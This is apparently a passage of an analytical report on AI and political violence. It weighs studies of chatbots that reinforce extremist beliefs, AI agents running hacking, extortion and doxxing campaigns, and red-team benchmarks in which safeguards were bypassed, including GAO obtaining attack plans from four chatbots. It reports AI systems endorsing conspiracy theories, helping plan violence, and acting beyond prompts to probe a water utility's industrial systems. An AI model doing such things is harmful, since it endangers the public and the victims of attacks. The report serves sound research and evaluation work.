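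The case predates ChatGPT by almost a year, so it did not involve the most capable chatbots. It shows that someone planning violence may confide in a chatbot and that the chatbot may fail to dissuade him, but not that Sarai gave him the idea. Judging whether it did would require knowing what he believed before the conversations began and whether his plan became firmer during them. Even then, a man who had already made up his mind might seek out a sympathetic listener, and the approval would look like a cause when it was partly a result of his choice.

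#### How chatbots respond to extremist talk

The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a British organization that studies extremism, tested how AI systems respond in such conversations. *Radicalisation in Closed Loops* (Dukić, Vela and Venkataramakrishnan, 2026), funded by the UK government's AI Security Institute, analysed about 1,800 responses from ten widely available systems, including general chatbots and AI companions. The prompts covered antisemitism, misogyny and hatred of migrants. They imitated three phases of radicalization, from first contact with extremist ideas, through the hardening of beliefs, to a move towards harmful action.

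Differences between the systems mattered more than differences between prompts. Arya, a chatbot from the American platform Gab, gave high-risk responses 162 times out of 180 (90%). The mainstream systems did so about once in 30 responses. Companion chatbots were riskier than general ones because they more often offered uncritical or emotional support. Anthropic's Claude was the only system that consistently recognized signs of radicalization and calmed the conversation.

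High-risk responses were more likely to reinforce harmful beliefs than to encourage violence directly, and the most common harm was endorsing conspiracy theories. In mainstream systems, the average risk score rose from 1.6 to 2.1 on a five-point scale as conversations continued. Responses did not become noticeably more cautious as prompts moved closer to violence, and systems tended to keep responding in the same manner once they had adopted it. High-risk responses therefore probably cluster, so most people who raise extremist ideas with a mainstream chatbot would see few or none, while a small number might have a conversation in which the chatbot repeatedly agrees with them.

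ISD's researchers wrote the prompts themselves, so the study measured what chatbots say, not how their responses affect users. They also began each conversation with extremist themes, which most users never raise. The findings make it plausible that some chatbots reinforce dangerous beliefs, but don't show how often this leads to violence.

#### The reply that radicalization is social

*Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats*, by Andrew Glazzard, David McIlhatton and Paul Martin, argues that people become terrorists through a complicated process rooted in their relationships with others. Technology may help, for example by exposing someone to extremist ideas, but it is rarely the cause. The three researchers found no study showing that militants use AI to pick out susceptible people and tailor propaganda to them, and they think no one has shown how a chatbot could automate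 radicalization. Research suggests that online activity in general speeds up radicalization, but they distrust the measurements because nobody can say exactly when it starts or ends.

ISD's researchers may agree that the process is social, but they worry that a private conversation with an agreeable chatbot removes a social check, since no friend or relative can object. Dass describes a related change. Islamic State once had "virtual planners", people in conflict zones who contacted sympathizers online and urged them to attack. Some lone attackers now turn to a chatbot for support instead. Planners wanted attacks to happen and pressed followers who hesitated, whereas general chatbots have no such aim and the mainstream ones often object, so the loss of the human planner could make some attacks less likely.

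Both sides could be right if the effect is rare. Suppose chatbots have 300 million users and push one in every ten million into violence. The sceptics would be right about practically every user, but there would still be 30 additional attackers, a large number compared with the 45 attacks that Europol counted in 2025. A survey of ordinary users would almost certainly miss an effect that small. So would crime statistics, if the additional attackers were spread over many countries and years.

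Detailed conversation logs would be more informative than either, especially if they begin before a person first mentions violence. Researchers could see whether the user or the chatbot introduced each step, and whether the user's ideas became more extreme after the chatbot agreed. They would also need logs from angry users who never attacked anyone, since many of them probably received similar responses. These would include conversations in which a chatbot talked someone out of an attack, which would not appear in a list of attacks.

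HSToday's *The Counterterrorism Threat Blind Spot* argues that radicalization by chatbot gives counter-terrorism services almost nothing to observe, because it happens in private and feels to the user like independent thought. Its main example partly contradicts this. Before an 18-year-old carried out a mass shooting at a school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026, OpenAI's automated systems had detected alarming behaviour and the company had banned the attacker's account, though the attacker got around the ban. OpenAI allegedly did not alert the police, and the province has said it will sue the company over this. If the suit goes ahead, the conversations that led to the ban could be disclosed in court, and others could judge whether the chatbot's replies encouraged the attacker, were neutral, or discouraged violence.

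## Does AI turn amateur hackers into capable saboteurs?

AI is more likely to make up for missing skill in hacking than anywhere else, because an agent can do the work itself. There is good evidence that single operators have used AI to steal data from more than a dozen organizations within weeks. The evidence on sabotage is much weaker. Investigators who have documented hacktivists damaging equipment have not linked the damage to AI, and in cases where AI clearly did much of the work, the hackers mostly stole data.

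### One hacktivist and 42 targets

In the spring of 2026, a French-speaking hacktivist used Anthropic's Claude against European political parties, media outlets, think tanks and the software companies that served them. Anthropic, which tracks the case as GTG-50029, counted 42 targets and found that the hacker had breached at least 14. Euronews reported in *L'IA d'Anthropic utilisée pour pirater plusieurs organisations d’extrême droite françaises* (2026) that the targets included several French far-right organizations. Loupia adds in *Un hacker français a utilisé Claude pour pirater des dizaines d’organisations* (2026) that the hacker acted alone and that one of the 14 breached organizations was a political party.

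Anthropic estimates that the hacker copied between 12 and 26 gigabytes of databases. They included details of party donors and members, payment data, a mailbox of 15,000 messages, and student applications, some of them from minors. About 140,000 records came from a single platform for managing political campaigns, and many of these could be used to infer a person's politics. At one media outlet, the hacker planted code that profiled the browsers of thousands of readers, and used it to look for a way into editorial staff accounts.

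The hacker then built a site for doxxing, or publishing people's private information to expose them. It combined the new material with tens of millions of records from older breaches, including national health numbers and information from the justice system. Visitors could search by name for people connected with the political movement. Paquette (2026), in *Comment un hacker a constitué un gigantesque fichier de sympathisants d’extrême droite*, reports that the hacker collected and sorted data on thousands of people, all linked to a French political party or to the magazine *Frontières*. Anthropic does not report whether anyone used the site to threaten the people listed. Even so, the exposure is hard to undo, because victims cannot take back a published political affiliation the way they can change a stolen password.

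The hacker ran the campaign for a month on Claude access keys that companies building software on the model had exposed by mistake. An access key is a code that identifies a customer and charges the work to its account, so the keys' owners paid for the computing and the hacker's requests blended in with theirs. That makes monitoring harder, because the AI company has to separate the abuse from a customer's ordinary work, and blocking one key does little to stop someone who has several. Paquette reports that the hacker also used at least one Chinese AI model. This fits the argument that the least careful provider sets the level of risk, but the hacker could equally have chosen the second model because it was cheaper or better at sorting names.

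The hacker directed AI agents that scouted websites, reviewed code and checked one another's findings. The hacker also used Claude to write and test an attack on a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, the software behind a large share of the world's websites. The attack worked on at least four victims. This is a lot of work for one person in a few weeks, and Anthropic presents it as a case of AI closing the gap between "low-level" hacktivists and well-resourced state teams. But Anthropic does not describe what this person had managed before using AI, so it is unclear how much AI added.

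### An extortionist and 17 organizations

The campaign resembles one that Anthropic had stopped a year earlier. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes a criminal who used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, in an extortion campaign that may have affected at least 17 organizations in a month, including government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions. The criminal copied victims' files and threatened to publish them, rather than locking the files and selling the key as extortionists often do. The demands ranged from $75,000 to $500,000 in bitcoin and were occasionally higher.

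The AI scanned for ways into victims' networks, helped the criminal move through them and chose which data to copy. It also used the stolen financial records to estimate how much each victim could pay, then wrote each one a separate ransom note. Anthropic reports the sums demanded but not what anyone paid, so the campaign's earnings are unknown.

In both cases, one operator used an AI agent inside many victims' networks. The motives differed, so the operations could fail at different points. An extortionist earns nothing unless the victim pays and the money arrives safely, while a hacktivist who wants to expose people succeeds once the data is public, even if the victim refuses to negotiate.

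### How amateur were the amateurs?

Neither person was obviously a beginner. The extortionist gave Claude Code a file of preferred methods, and somebody who can write down a working method for breaking into companies already knows a good deal. Anthropic stresses, however, that the file was only a guide and that the AI still decided how to get into each network. The French hacktivist built a tool to find and check exposed keys, coordinated several agents and tried out an attack on a test copy before using it.

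Building tools used to be good evidence of skill, but it is now ambiguous because AI may have written them. The conversation logs could show how much skill the user contributed, by revealing whether they specified the design and caught errors or only described a goal and accepted whatever the AI produced. Anthropic holds the logs and judged that AI had made the difference, but it has not published enough of them for outsiders to check.

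A less dramatic case in the August 2025 report is better evidence that AI can substitute for skill. North Korean workers used false identities to get remote jobs at foreign technology companies and earn money for the state. Without Claude, they appeared unable to perform basic technical tasks or write professional messages. Workers in such schemes once needed extensive training. However, they mostly asked Claude for routine website programming, and nobody was trying to stop their code from working. Hackers face defenders who close holes and remove intruders, so this case does not show that a beginner could use AI to break in.

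### A study of 832 banned accounts

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) uses a larger sample than two cases. The three Anthropic researchers studied 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. The sample includes only banned accounts for which investigators knew enough about what the user had done. The researchers summarised each account and matched the behaviour to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. They recorded 13,873 actions of 482 kinds.

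They then gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, which adds up three parts: how threatening the actor is, how much the model contributed to the harm requested, and the impact, whether observed or only possible. Traditional formulas for cyber risk multiply their factors, so that a zero anywhere makes the whole risk zero. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an account gets 20 points for the actor and 35 for the model's contribution but none for impact, because the user wrote working malware and never used it. Adding gives 55, while multiplying gives nothing:

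20 + 35 + 0 = 55

20 × 35 × 0 = 0

Addition suits Anthropic's purpose because the company wants to catch that user before there is a victim. The drawback, as Guru and colleagues acknowledge, is that a high score does not predict that an attack will succeed. An account can score well above average without having harmed anyone.

Between the first and second halves of the year, the share of accounts with a medium or higher score rose from about 33% to 56%. Guru and colleagues conclude that users are moving towards riskier work without becoming more skilled. The typical account used AI for 16 techniques in each half, but the mix changed. Requests to build attack tools fell by 12%, and requests for phishing, the use of deceptive messages to steal passwords, fell by 8.6%. Requests to look up user accounts, which usually come from hackers already inside a network, rose by 8.9%.

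Guru and colleagues accept that better detection may have contributed to the rise. If Anthropic's investigators became better at spotting work inside victims' networks, accounts doing that work would make up more of the sample even if hackers had not changed. Measuring the share of accounts above a risk threshold may also exaggerate the shift. The average score over the year was 46.8, and if many accounts sat just below the threshold between low and medium risk, a rise of a few points would move many of them across it. The change in the average score between the two halves of the year would be more informative than the change in that share.

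Among these hackers, technical skill was only weakly related to the rest of the score, with a correlation of 0.28. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two rise in perfect step, and 0 that they have no straight-line relationship. Squaring the figure gives the share of the variation in one that goes with variation in the other:

0.28² ≈ 0.08

Skill therefore accounts for about 8% of the differences in the rest of the score. One possible explanation is that AI has made skill less of an advantage, so that what people ask for now matters more than what they know. The study's methods could also explain the weak relationship. Investigators judged skill partly from work that an AI had helped to do, and errors in measuring skill would weaken its correlation with the rest of the score. The sample also leaves out people whose activity was too slight to analyse, probably including many beginners who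 got nowhere. If skill mainly determines who gets started, a study of people who did will understate its importance.

Only 54 of the 832 accounts, or 6.5%, used AI to move from one computer to others inside a victim's network. This step takes an attacker from a break-in at the edge of an organization to control over it, and the 54 had an average score of 56.4, almost 10 points above the average for all accounts. Most of the other users wanted help with preparation, and two-thirds of all the accounts asked for help writing malware. Help Net Security's *AI is helping low-skill hackers pull off advanced cyberattacks* quotes the researchers as writing that AI can now do such work inside a network for hackers who lack the knowledge to do it alone. The 54 accounts show that this happens, but also that, up to March 2026, it was rare even among people Anthropic had banned for hacking.

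### Does one person now match a state?

CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* takes its headline from Anthropic's argument that states and lone hackers now differ mainly in intent. The French hacktivist does compare well with a state in number of targets. The hacktivist targeted 42 organizations, while Anthropic's September 2026 report identifies a little over 20 targeted by a Russian espionage group, probably the one that Western governments attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service.

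But the Russian group targeted defence ministries, intelligence bodies, embassies and drone makers, many of which expect such attacks and pay people to stop them. It broke into companies that run hotel Wi-Fi to reach particular guests, and its AI agents rebuilt its malware whenever security software began to recognize it. A think tank's website is much easier to break into. To show that a lone amateur can match a state, Anthropic would need a case of an amateur breaking into the kind of organization that states find difficult to breach.

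Anthropic describes the attacks in its report as familiar, since they relied mostly on stolen passwords, exposed services and outdated software. It writes that no operation depended on an entirely novel technique. That seems slightly inconsistent with the undocumented WordPress flaw, unless the flaw was new but of a known type. People still chose the targets, and several of the most serious break-ins came from hackers who directed every step themselves.

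Two undergraduates in Hunan, China, come closer to showing what a small team can do with AI. They were part of an espionage operation that targeted about fifty organizations. In a month, one of the group's automated searches found more than a dozen possible previously unknown flaws in network equipment, the kind of discovery that used to distinguish well-funded teams. But the students were hardly amateurs. Both were studying computing, and one had interned at a security company and was interviewing for a job in offensive hacking.

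OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), published in October a year earlier, was more reassuring. It found no evidence that the company's models had given hackers new offensive capabilities. Hackers had added ChatGPT to their existing methods, and because it refused openly malicious requests, they asked it for harmless-looking pieces of code to assemble elsewhere. The two companies' conclusions differ partly because of timing and partly because the hackers OpenAI studied were getting help with code, while those Anthropic studied were letting agents run the intrusion. OpenAI also looked for abilities that nobody could get from public sources, whereas Anthropic asked how much AI had added for the people using it. Those questions can have different answers because a method that every professional knows may still be far beyond an amateur.

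The main change, then, is cheaper labour. That matters a great deal for organizations that used to be safe because they were not worth a skilled person's time. Hacktivists care about small political parties, magazines and campaign groups, which are poorly defended and hold sensitive lists of names but have little that a spy or a thief would want.

### Has AI changed cybercrime as a whole?

If AI were turning large numbers of beginners into hackers, the effects should be visible where beginners gather. For *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) collected 97,895 AI-related threads from underground cybercrime forums, dating from ChatGPT's release in November 2022 to December 2025, and read more than 3,000 closely. They later extended the sample to July 2026, and up to that point they found "no empirical evidence of major structural disruption" in the hacking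 side of cybercrime.

People who could already program saved time with AI, much as they had by searching the web for a fix. Beginners gained little from it and did better with ready-made attack scripts, which circulate on the forums free or for a small price. Those scripts are the baseline for measuring uplift. A novice in 2021 did not have to write an attack from scratch, so an AI that can write one adds less than it seems to. Learning was also social. Newcomers came to the forums as much for company and reputation as for knowledge, and a chatbot supplies neither company nor reputation.

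Much of the excitement on the forums was about chatbots advertised as built for crime, but Hughes and colleagues found hardly anyone who described succeeding with them. The self-declared makers of one eventually admitted that it was just an unrestricted chatbot that anybody could reproduce. Safeguards on the mainstream models also frustrated forum users, who complained from late 2024 that a jailbreak usually stopped working within a week and that the open models on which old jailbreaks still worked were slower and much less useful. Juelich's point about groups that keep coming back still applies, but the repeated effort seems to have deterred ordinary criminals.

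AI made more difference to spam websites, social media bots and romance scams. This is consistent with criminals having adopted it faster than militants, mainly to deceive people. Programming with AI became normal on the forums from January 2026, but newcomers then complained that they needed expertise to get anything useful out of it.

The study covers only open forums, so it misses invitation-only groups and people who work alone. Hughes and colleagues reply that if AI gave hackers large gains, somebody would be selling tools or lessons based on them, and they found no such market. This is a good argument about people who hack for money, but it is weaker for hacktivists, who may have nothing to sell and no wish to advertise. The French hacker worked without an accomplice and could easily have left no trace on a forum.

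Hughes and colleagues give another reason why criminals' experience with AI may be a poor guide to hacktivists'. They argue that most cybercrime is now limited by the tedious work around the hacking, such as finding customers, running servers and turning stolen goods into spendable money, rather than by technical skill. AI that improves the hacking therefore doesn't solve a criminal's main problem. Hacktivists have no customers to find or money to launder, so hacking is a larger share of their work, and the same help could make more difference to them.

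### Stealing data and breaking things

The French campaign was mostly theft and exposure. The hacker also tampered with victims' systems, and corrupted one victim's backups so that restoring them would let the hacker back in. Anthropic thinks the purpose was to keep access, and describes no attempt to shut anything down. The extortionist threatened to publish files but did not lock them. In October 2026, The Hacker News' *CyberXero Uses Claude Code in Campaign That Stole Over 628,000 Ukrainian Records* (2026) described a similar campaign, in which hackers using Anthropic's agent reached the administration pages of 429 websites and took the records from four Ukrainian organizations.

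Theft and sabotage both begin with breaking into a network, so progress in one would sometimes carry over to the other. Anyone who can copy a company's database can usually delete it too, but thieves seldom do because they want something else. In one of Anthropic's criminal cases, hackers who had broken into an energy company claimed that they could control the current flowing to electric car chargers in customers' homes. If the claim was true, only their interest in money kept the theft from becoming sabotage.

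Damaging industrial equipment is usually harder than breaking into an office network. Offices run on ordinary computers that hackers know well, while pumps, valves and generators run on specialized control systems that differ from site to site. An intruder has to reach those systems, which careful operators keep separate from the office network, and then understand the industrial process well enough to know which changes would do harm and which would only set off an alarm.

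Self-described hacktivists had sabotaged industrial systems before ChatGPT existed. *From Protest to Power Plant* (2025), a study of hacktivists who escalate to physical effects, describes how Predatory Sparrow, a purportedly pro-Israel group, attacked the industrial systems of three Iranian steel manufacturers in June 2022 and caused physical effects. In 2023, CyberAv3ngers, a group linked to Iran's Revolutionary Guard, targeted control systems in critical infrastructure. Many claims of such attacks are unverified or exaggerated, according to the study.

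### Water plants, dairy farms and open doors

CISA's *Pro-Russia Hacktivists Conduct Opportunistic Attacks Against US and Global Critical Infrastructure* (2025) is the fullest official account of hacktivist attacks on industry. The American cybersecurity agency published the advisory on 9 December 2025 with other American agencies and partners in 13 other countries. It covers attacks on water, food and energy systems by four groups and their affiliates. The attackers looked for control screens that operators had left reachable from the internet, often with a weak password, a factory-set one or none. They then changed settings, turned off alarms or locked the operators out.

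The attacks usually left staff unable to monitor the process for a while, and they had to run it by hand. Some attacks caused physical damage, but none had injured anyone by December 2025. The groups published videos of their break-ins and regularly exaggerated what they had done. They often named the wrong victim because they tried to identify the equipment's owner only after breaking in. Some of the shutdowns they claimed may have been the operators' response to the break-in.

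These attacks needed very little skill, and the agencies' description of the groups' methods does not mention AI. That omission alone is weak evidence that the groups did not use it, since an investigator at a water plant can see what an intruder did but not whether the intruder consulted a chatbot beforehand. The omission is more persuasive because entry was so easy. AI can add little to the chance of getting in when a control screen has no password, though it might help someone find more such screens.

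The groups' independence is also doubtful. The agencies think Russian military intelligence probably supported the creation of Cyber Army of Russia Reborn, which claimed intrusions at a European wastewater plant and two American dairy farms in late 2023. They attribute a second group, NoName057(16), to a youth-monitoring centre set up on the Kremlin's behalf. Z-Pentest is closer to a volunteer group. Administrators of the other two founded it in September 2024, partly because they were unhappy with the support they got, but they brought what they had learned under military intelligence.

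The fourth group, Sector16, is the closest example here of amateurs becoming saboteurs. It formed in January 2025 as a novice group, first claimed an intrusion jointly with Z-Pentest, and then began claiming others alone. The agencies think it may have had indirect support from the Russian government. If its claims are even partly true, it learned a simple method from more experienced allies within a few months. Militants have long learned this way, through personal ties and easily copied techniques, and there is no sign that Sector16 needed a language model to do it.

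All four groups lacked an understanding of the machinery. The agencies report that the groups often misunderstood the processes they were trying to disrupt and could not predict what their changes would do. This limited the harm but also made it erratic, since altering settings at random may do nothing or may be disastrous. Coaching by a chatbot could in principle fill this gap in knowledge.

### The water utility in Monterrey

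One incident shows AI starting to supply the industrial knowledge that amateur hackers lack. Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unknown hacker broke into several Mexican government organizations, using Claude for most of the technical work and OpenAI's GPT models to analyse the results. One victim was the utility that provides water and drainage to the Monterrey area. Dragos, which sells security for industrial systems, analysed more than 350 files from the campaign, most of them malicious scripts that AI had written. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* reports that the hacker had shown no previous interest in industrial targets and no meaningful knowledge of them.

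In January 2026 the hacker entered the utility's office network and asked Claude to survey it. Claude found a server that connected the office network to the industrial systems and, without prompting, identified what it was and why it would be valuable. It read the manufacturer's documentation, then used an automated method to try to guess the password. The attempt failed, and Dragos found no sign that the hacker got into the control systems by any other route.

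AI's role in this case is proven and was substantial. Claude identified a server that the hacker would probably have passed over, and an attack on it was under way within hours. The attack ended in a failed login, so the case doesn't show whether Claude could have explained how to damage a water supply. Dragos concludes that current models give attackers no new industrial capabilities, though they make industrial systems easier to spot for someone already inside the office network. Dragos has a commercial reason to take the threat seriously, which makes its restraint more credible.

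The Monterrey hacker's motive is unknown, so this may not be a hacktivist case, but it is useful to compare with the Russian groups' attacks. Those groups got into plants through unprotected control screens but did not understand what they were looking at. The Monterrey hacker had an AI that could interpret the equipment, but could not get past a password. A group with both an unprotected screen and the AI would have got past each of these obstacles. Whether it could then cause the damage it intended would depend on how well the model could interpret that particular plant, and on whether the operators could still switch to manual control in time.

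## What threat reports and chatbot tests can and cannot show

Dragos could follow the Monterrey break-in almost step by step because it had more than 350 of the campaign's files. Evidence about how militants use AI is rarely that complete. An AI company, a social media platform, a police force and a researcher each see a different part of an operation, and most of them have something to gain or lose from what they publish. Chatbot tests show only what a model will tell someone who asks, which is at most the start of an attack.

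### What each source can see

AI companies can see how users prepare because their records hold the user's questions, the model's answers and the time of each. These records include failed attempts that would never reach a court. ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) notes, for instance, that the users in Yemen whom Anthropic described in September had tried unsuccessfully to build missiles with its model's help. But once a company closes an account, it usually cannot tell whether the user gave up, went ahead or moved to a competitor.

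Companies can also misjudge what they see. According to The Star's *Study says AI chatbots help plot attacks*, OpenAI banned an account linked to the Tumbler Ridge attacker eight months before the shooting, but has said it did not tell the police because nothing pointed to an imminent attack.

Threat reports describe only a selection of the misuse that companies find. Anthropic says the cases in its September 2026 report "aren't typical misuse", and the account of one hacktivist who breached 14 organizations doesn't show how many others failed. Anthropic's study of 832 banned accounts is broader, but it also leaves out everyone the company didn't catch.

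Social media platforms and the organizations that monitor them can see what is distributed. In the month to 15 November 2025, a small team at Tech Against Terrorism used open sources and simple searches to find and report 10,000 web addresses carrying terrorist content, much of it on mainstream social media. This is good evidence that the material is easy to find, but it does not show how much of it AI produced or whether it changed anyone's mind. Such searches would also miss a commander's private conversation with a chatbot.

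Police see the plots they catch and the attacks they fail to prevent. Only they can connect a chatbot's answer to what somebody built, because they can seize phones, question suspects and examine the device itself. Hadley (2026), in *Guardrails Under Test*, calls arrests and prosecutions "a lagging indicator", because they reflect conduct from months or years earlier and include only the cases that led to charges. Security agencies also publish little. More may come out in court. According to DW, an expert told a British parliamentary inquiry in late 2025 that court filings and forensic reports increasingly document suspects' chat logs. However, prosecutors mainly have to prove what a suspect did and intended, and the suspect's questions are often enough for that. The chatbot's answers, which matter more for judging uplift, may not be made public.

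Interviewers can learn what the groups they reach did in the past. Former members of Boko Haram could explain who had trained them and why their leaders restricted access, which no chat log would show. But researchers can interview only people who have left a group, survived and agreed to talk.

Private use of an open-weight model does not appear in any of these sources unless police later seize the computer. Hadley thinks this should particularly worry the sceptics, who argue that terrorists prefer tools that are accessible, cheap, simple and easy to adapt. An open-weight model without safeguards is all of these. It also avoids the main drawback of a company-run chatbot, which is an account that someone can monitor or close.

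So far, researchers can document the supply of uncensored AI models much better than their use by militants. *Almost two-thirds of AI systems fail terrorism-related safety tests* (Kitson, 2026) reports that Tech Against Terrorism found more than 29,000 repositories on Hugging Face in September 2026 that promoted models without censorship or security measures. The organization found no evidence that extremist groups were using these tools, apart from one extremist chatbot. This is weak reassurance, because private use would leave little evidence.

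The largest open-weight models are a partial exception. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3, which at 2.8 trillion parameters (the numbers learned in training) is too big to run at home. Hadley expects that someone could offer a version without safeguards as an online service from a country with lax rules. The service's operator would have records of what militants asked, but little reason to hand them over.

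### Interests and repeated evidence

AI companies have reasons both to publish cases of misuse and to withhold them. A report on a thwarted operation shows that the company is vigilant and, less directly, that its product is powerful. A report on an attack that the company could have prevented exposes it to lawsuits, and the family of a girl badly injured at Tumbler Ridge is already suing OpenAI. Anthropic says it publishes because it has a responsibility to disclose misuse and hopes other developers will recognize the same patterns on their services. That may be sincere, but readers will probably still learn more about operations that companies stopped than about ones they missed.

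Campaigning organizations want their findings to change policy. Tech Against Terrorism paid for its own benchmark and offers to help AI developers build its categories of misuse into their safety testing. Its director, Hadley, also runs an AI company, QuantSpark AI, and argues that people who fund AI safety spend too much on remote catastrophes and too little on harms such as terrorism. Security bodies gain money and powers when a threat looks serious, and outsiders can't easily check their judgement because the evidence is secret. These interests are a good reason to look closely at how an organization defines a failure or an AI-assisted plot, though they don't make its findings wrong.

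Sources that look independent may also be repeating one another. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) investigates for Congress and has no AI product to sell, but its *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) credits its examples of AI-assisted cyberattacks to "industry reporting". An attack described in both a company report and a government report may therefore rest on a single piece of evidence. Lists of violent plots also overlap. The Pirkkala stabbing is in both Wells's survey and the AI Incident Database, so adding the two lists together would count it twice.

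### How AI cases can rise without any new capability

Suppose a country has 100 attack plots every year, and that the share of plotters who use a chatbot rises from 10% to 40% over a few years. These numbers, like the others in this example, are invented. The number of AI-assisted plots quadruples although the number of plots has not changed:

100 × 0.10 = 10

100 × 0.40 = 40

If one plot in five succeeds, with or without a chatbot, then 20 attacks succeed in both years, but the number of those involving AI rises from 2 to 8. Deaths "linked to AI" would probably rise steeply too, even if the total number of deaths stayed the same.

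Better detection can exaggerate the trend further. If AI-assisted plots rose from 10 to 40, but police at first examined suspects' chatbot histories in only half of the cases, they would have found 5 of the first 10. If they later examined every case, they would find all 40, and the official count would have risen eightfold instead of fourfold.

The count would look exactly the same if AI did help. Say chatbots raise a plotter's chance of success from 20% to 30%. The expected number of successful attacks then goes from 21 in the first year to 24 in the later one:

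10 × 0.3 + 90 × 0.2 = 21

40 × 0.3 + 60 × 0.2 = 24

A rise of three is hard to notice because the total typically varies by about four from year to year by chance. The useful comparison is between the success rates of plotters who used AI (30%) and those who did not (20%). Even that comparison could mislead if the AI users differed in other ways, such as being younger or less experienced.

Tech Against Terrorism's tracker of more than 30 cases and ICCT's dataset cannot distinguish between these possibilities, because both contain only cases involving AI. Hadley expects that the tracker's total "will look quaint soon enough". That is very likely, but the total would be just as likely to grow if AI added nothing.

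### Three tests of chatbots

Researchers can test chatbots directly without waiting for attackers to use them. Three organizations published such tests in 2026, all with alarming headlines, but they asked quite different questions.

Tech Against Terrorism's *AI Terrorism Blind Spot* (2026), released on 1 July, reports a pilot benchmark in which the organization put almost 2,500 questions to 27 models, 23 of them open-weight. All the questions were in English and covered 26 of about 150 kinds of misuse on the organization's list. The testers asked each question once and did not try again after a refusal. The models fully refused in 57% of responses, and in another 15% they began with a refusal but then supplied the content.

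About a third of the responses gave what the testers judged to be usable help beyond an ordinary web search. DW gives the figure as 32%. The sample included two models whose safeguards other people had removed, and these complied with 89% and 100% of requests. If every model got the same number of questions, and every one of those two models' compliant answers counted as usable help, leaving them out would bring the figure down to about 27%:

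(27 × 0.32 − 0.89 − 1.00) ÷ 25 ≈ 0.27

So altered models do not explain the result. But the finding is an average across a broad range of models, and it gives a little-used open model the same weight as a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users.

Anthropic's Claude and Falcon3, a model from Abu Dhabi, ranked safest. MiniMax, a Chinese model, ranked just behind them, and two models from the French company Mistral ranked lowest apart from the altered pair. Models refused most questions about explosives but only about a third of those about knives and acquiring firearms. Hadley concludes that developers built safeguards around the questions they expected. Compliance with technically identical requests ranged from 17% to 42% depending on small changes in wording. Each model answered about 92 questions, or three or four for each kind of misuse, so comparing individual models on a single kind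 would be unreliable.

In October the organization extended the benchmark to more than 130 models and reported that three in five had failed. According to CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* (2026), a model failed if it scored below 90 out of 100 or gave "one complete, specific answer about a mass-casualty subject". That is a reasonable standard for a subject where a single answer could be dangerous, but it makes the failure rate depend on how many questions the testers ask. Suppose a model gives a complete answer to one such question in every 200. It has about a 10% chance of failing a test with 20 of these questions, and about a 63% chance with 200:

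1 − 0.995²⁰ ≈ 0.10

1 − 0.995²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

The failure rate also depends on the mix of models tested, because every model with its safeguards removed failed. If, say, 40 of 130 models had their safeguards removed, the failure rate among the other 90 would be about 42% rather than the overall 60%. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B scored 97 before its safeguards were removed and about 3 afterwards. Meta replied that its systems undergo rigorous safety testing and that its terms forbid illegal use, but neither helps much once someone else has altered a downloaded copy.

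The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaigning organization, published a test of ten chatbots on 11 March 2026, having worked on it with the broadcaster CNN. Between November and December 2025, researchers posing as 13-year-old boys in the United States and Ireland gave the chatbots 18 scenarios, including school shootings, bombings of religious sites and assassinations. Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds* lists the chatbots as ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Copilot, Meta AI, DeepSeek, Perplexity, Snapchat's My AI, Character.AI and Replika. The prompts contained clues to a violent motive that an attentive listener would have noticed, such as racist language or the vocabulary of misogynist forums.

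Eight of the ten chatbots helped in more than half of their responses. ASIS International reports the highest rates as 100% for Perplexity and 97% for Meta AI. Only Claude and My AI refused more than half the time, and only Claude consistently discouraged the user, in 76% of its responses. Character.AI sometimes encouraged violence as well as giving information.

Meta said it had taken "immediate steps to fix the issue identified". Google said the researchers had tested an older model that no longer powered Gemini. Gizmodo's *AI Chatbots Are Mostly Helpful When Planning Public Acts of Violence* described the findings as limited in scope and statistical rigour, but still eyebrow-raising. The findings are most informative about how a chatbot responds to an angry teenager who makes little effort to hide that anger, and less so about an adult cell with a plan, which would ask different questions.

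GAO ran the third test at the request of Senator Maggie Hassan, and the results became public on 18 November 2026. *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (GAO, 2026) covers the four most used chatbots in April 2026 (Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini). Investigators randomly assigned two of them to a scenario about a bombing meant to cause mass casualties and two to one about an attack on the electricity grid. With each chatbot, they had a plan with a method and a specific location in less than 12 hours. Every chatbot's safeguards reacted at some point, for example by refusing or suspending the account, but the investigators got past them every time. They checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts, including the commander of a big-city bomb squad.

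GAO tested each of the four chatbots only once, got a plan every time, and did not disclose which chatbot produced which plan. If investigators like these succeeded only half the time, they would get four successes in a row about 6% of the time (0.5⁴). The result therefore suggests that skilled and persistent people could usually get a plan out of these systems in the spring of 2026, but it does not show how often a novice would succeed.

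According to Talk 650 KSTE's *AI Chatbots Generate Terror Plans, GAO Report Finds* (2026), Anthropic acknowledged that determined users could bypass AI safeguards, while Google and OpenAI said GAO had tested earlier models. All four companies told GAO they had since improved their systems. Seven months passed between the tests and their publication, and a company can claim such improvements after almost any test of this kind. Running the same test on the new models would check that claim.

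The investigators' persistence explains why Claude gave GAO a plan despite ranking at or near the top in the first two tests. Tech Against Terrorism stopped at the first refusal, while GAO's investigators kept trying. A model that is good at recognizing dangerous requests may still comply when someone asks again, so a high refusal rate is most reassuring about people who would give up after a refusal.

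Even GAO's test was short compared with a months-long relationship between a user and a chatbot. The Christchurch Call Foundation, which works to stop terrorists using the internet, is working with a partner to develop a benchmark based on simulated conversations, according to Digital Public Square's *Can AI Chatbots Safely Navigate Conversations Involving Radicalization to Violence?* Hadley also plans to add longer conversations to his benchmark.

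### Helpful compared with what?

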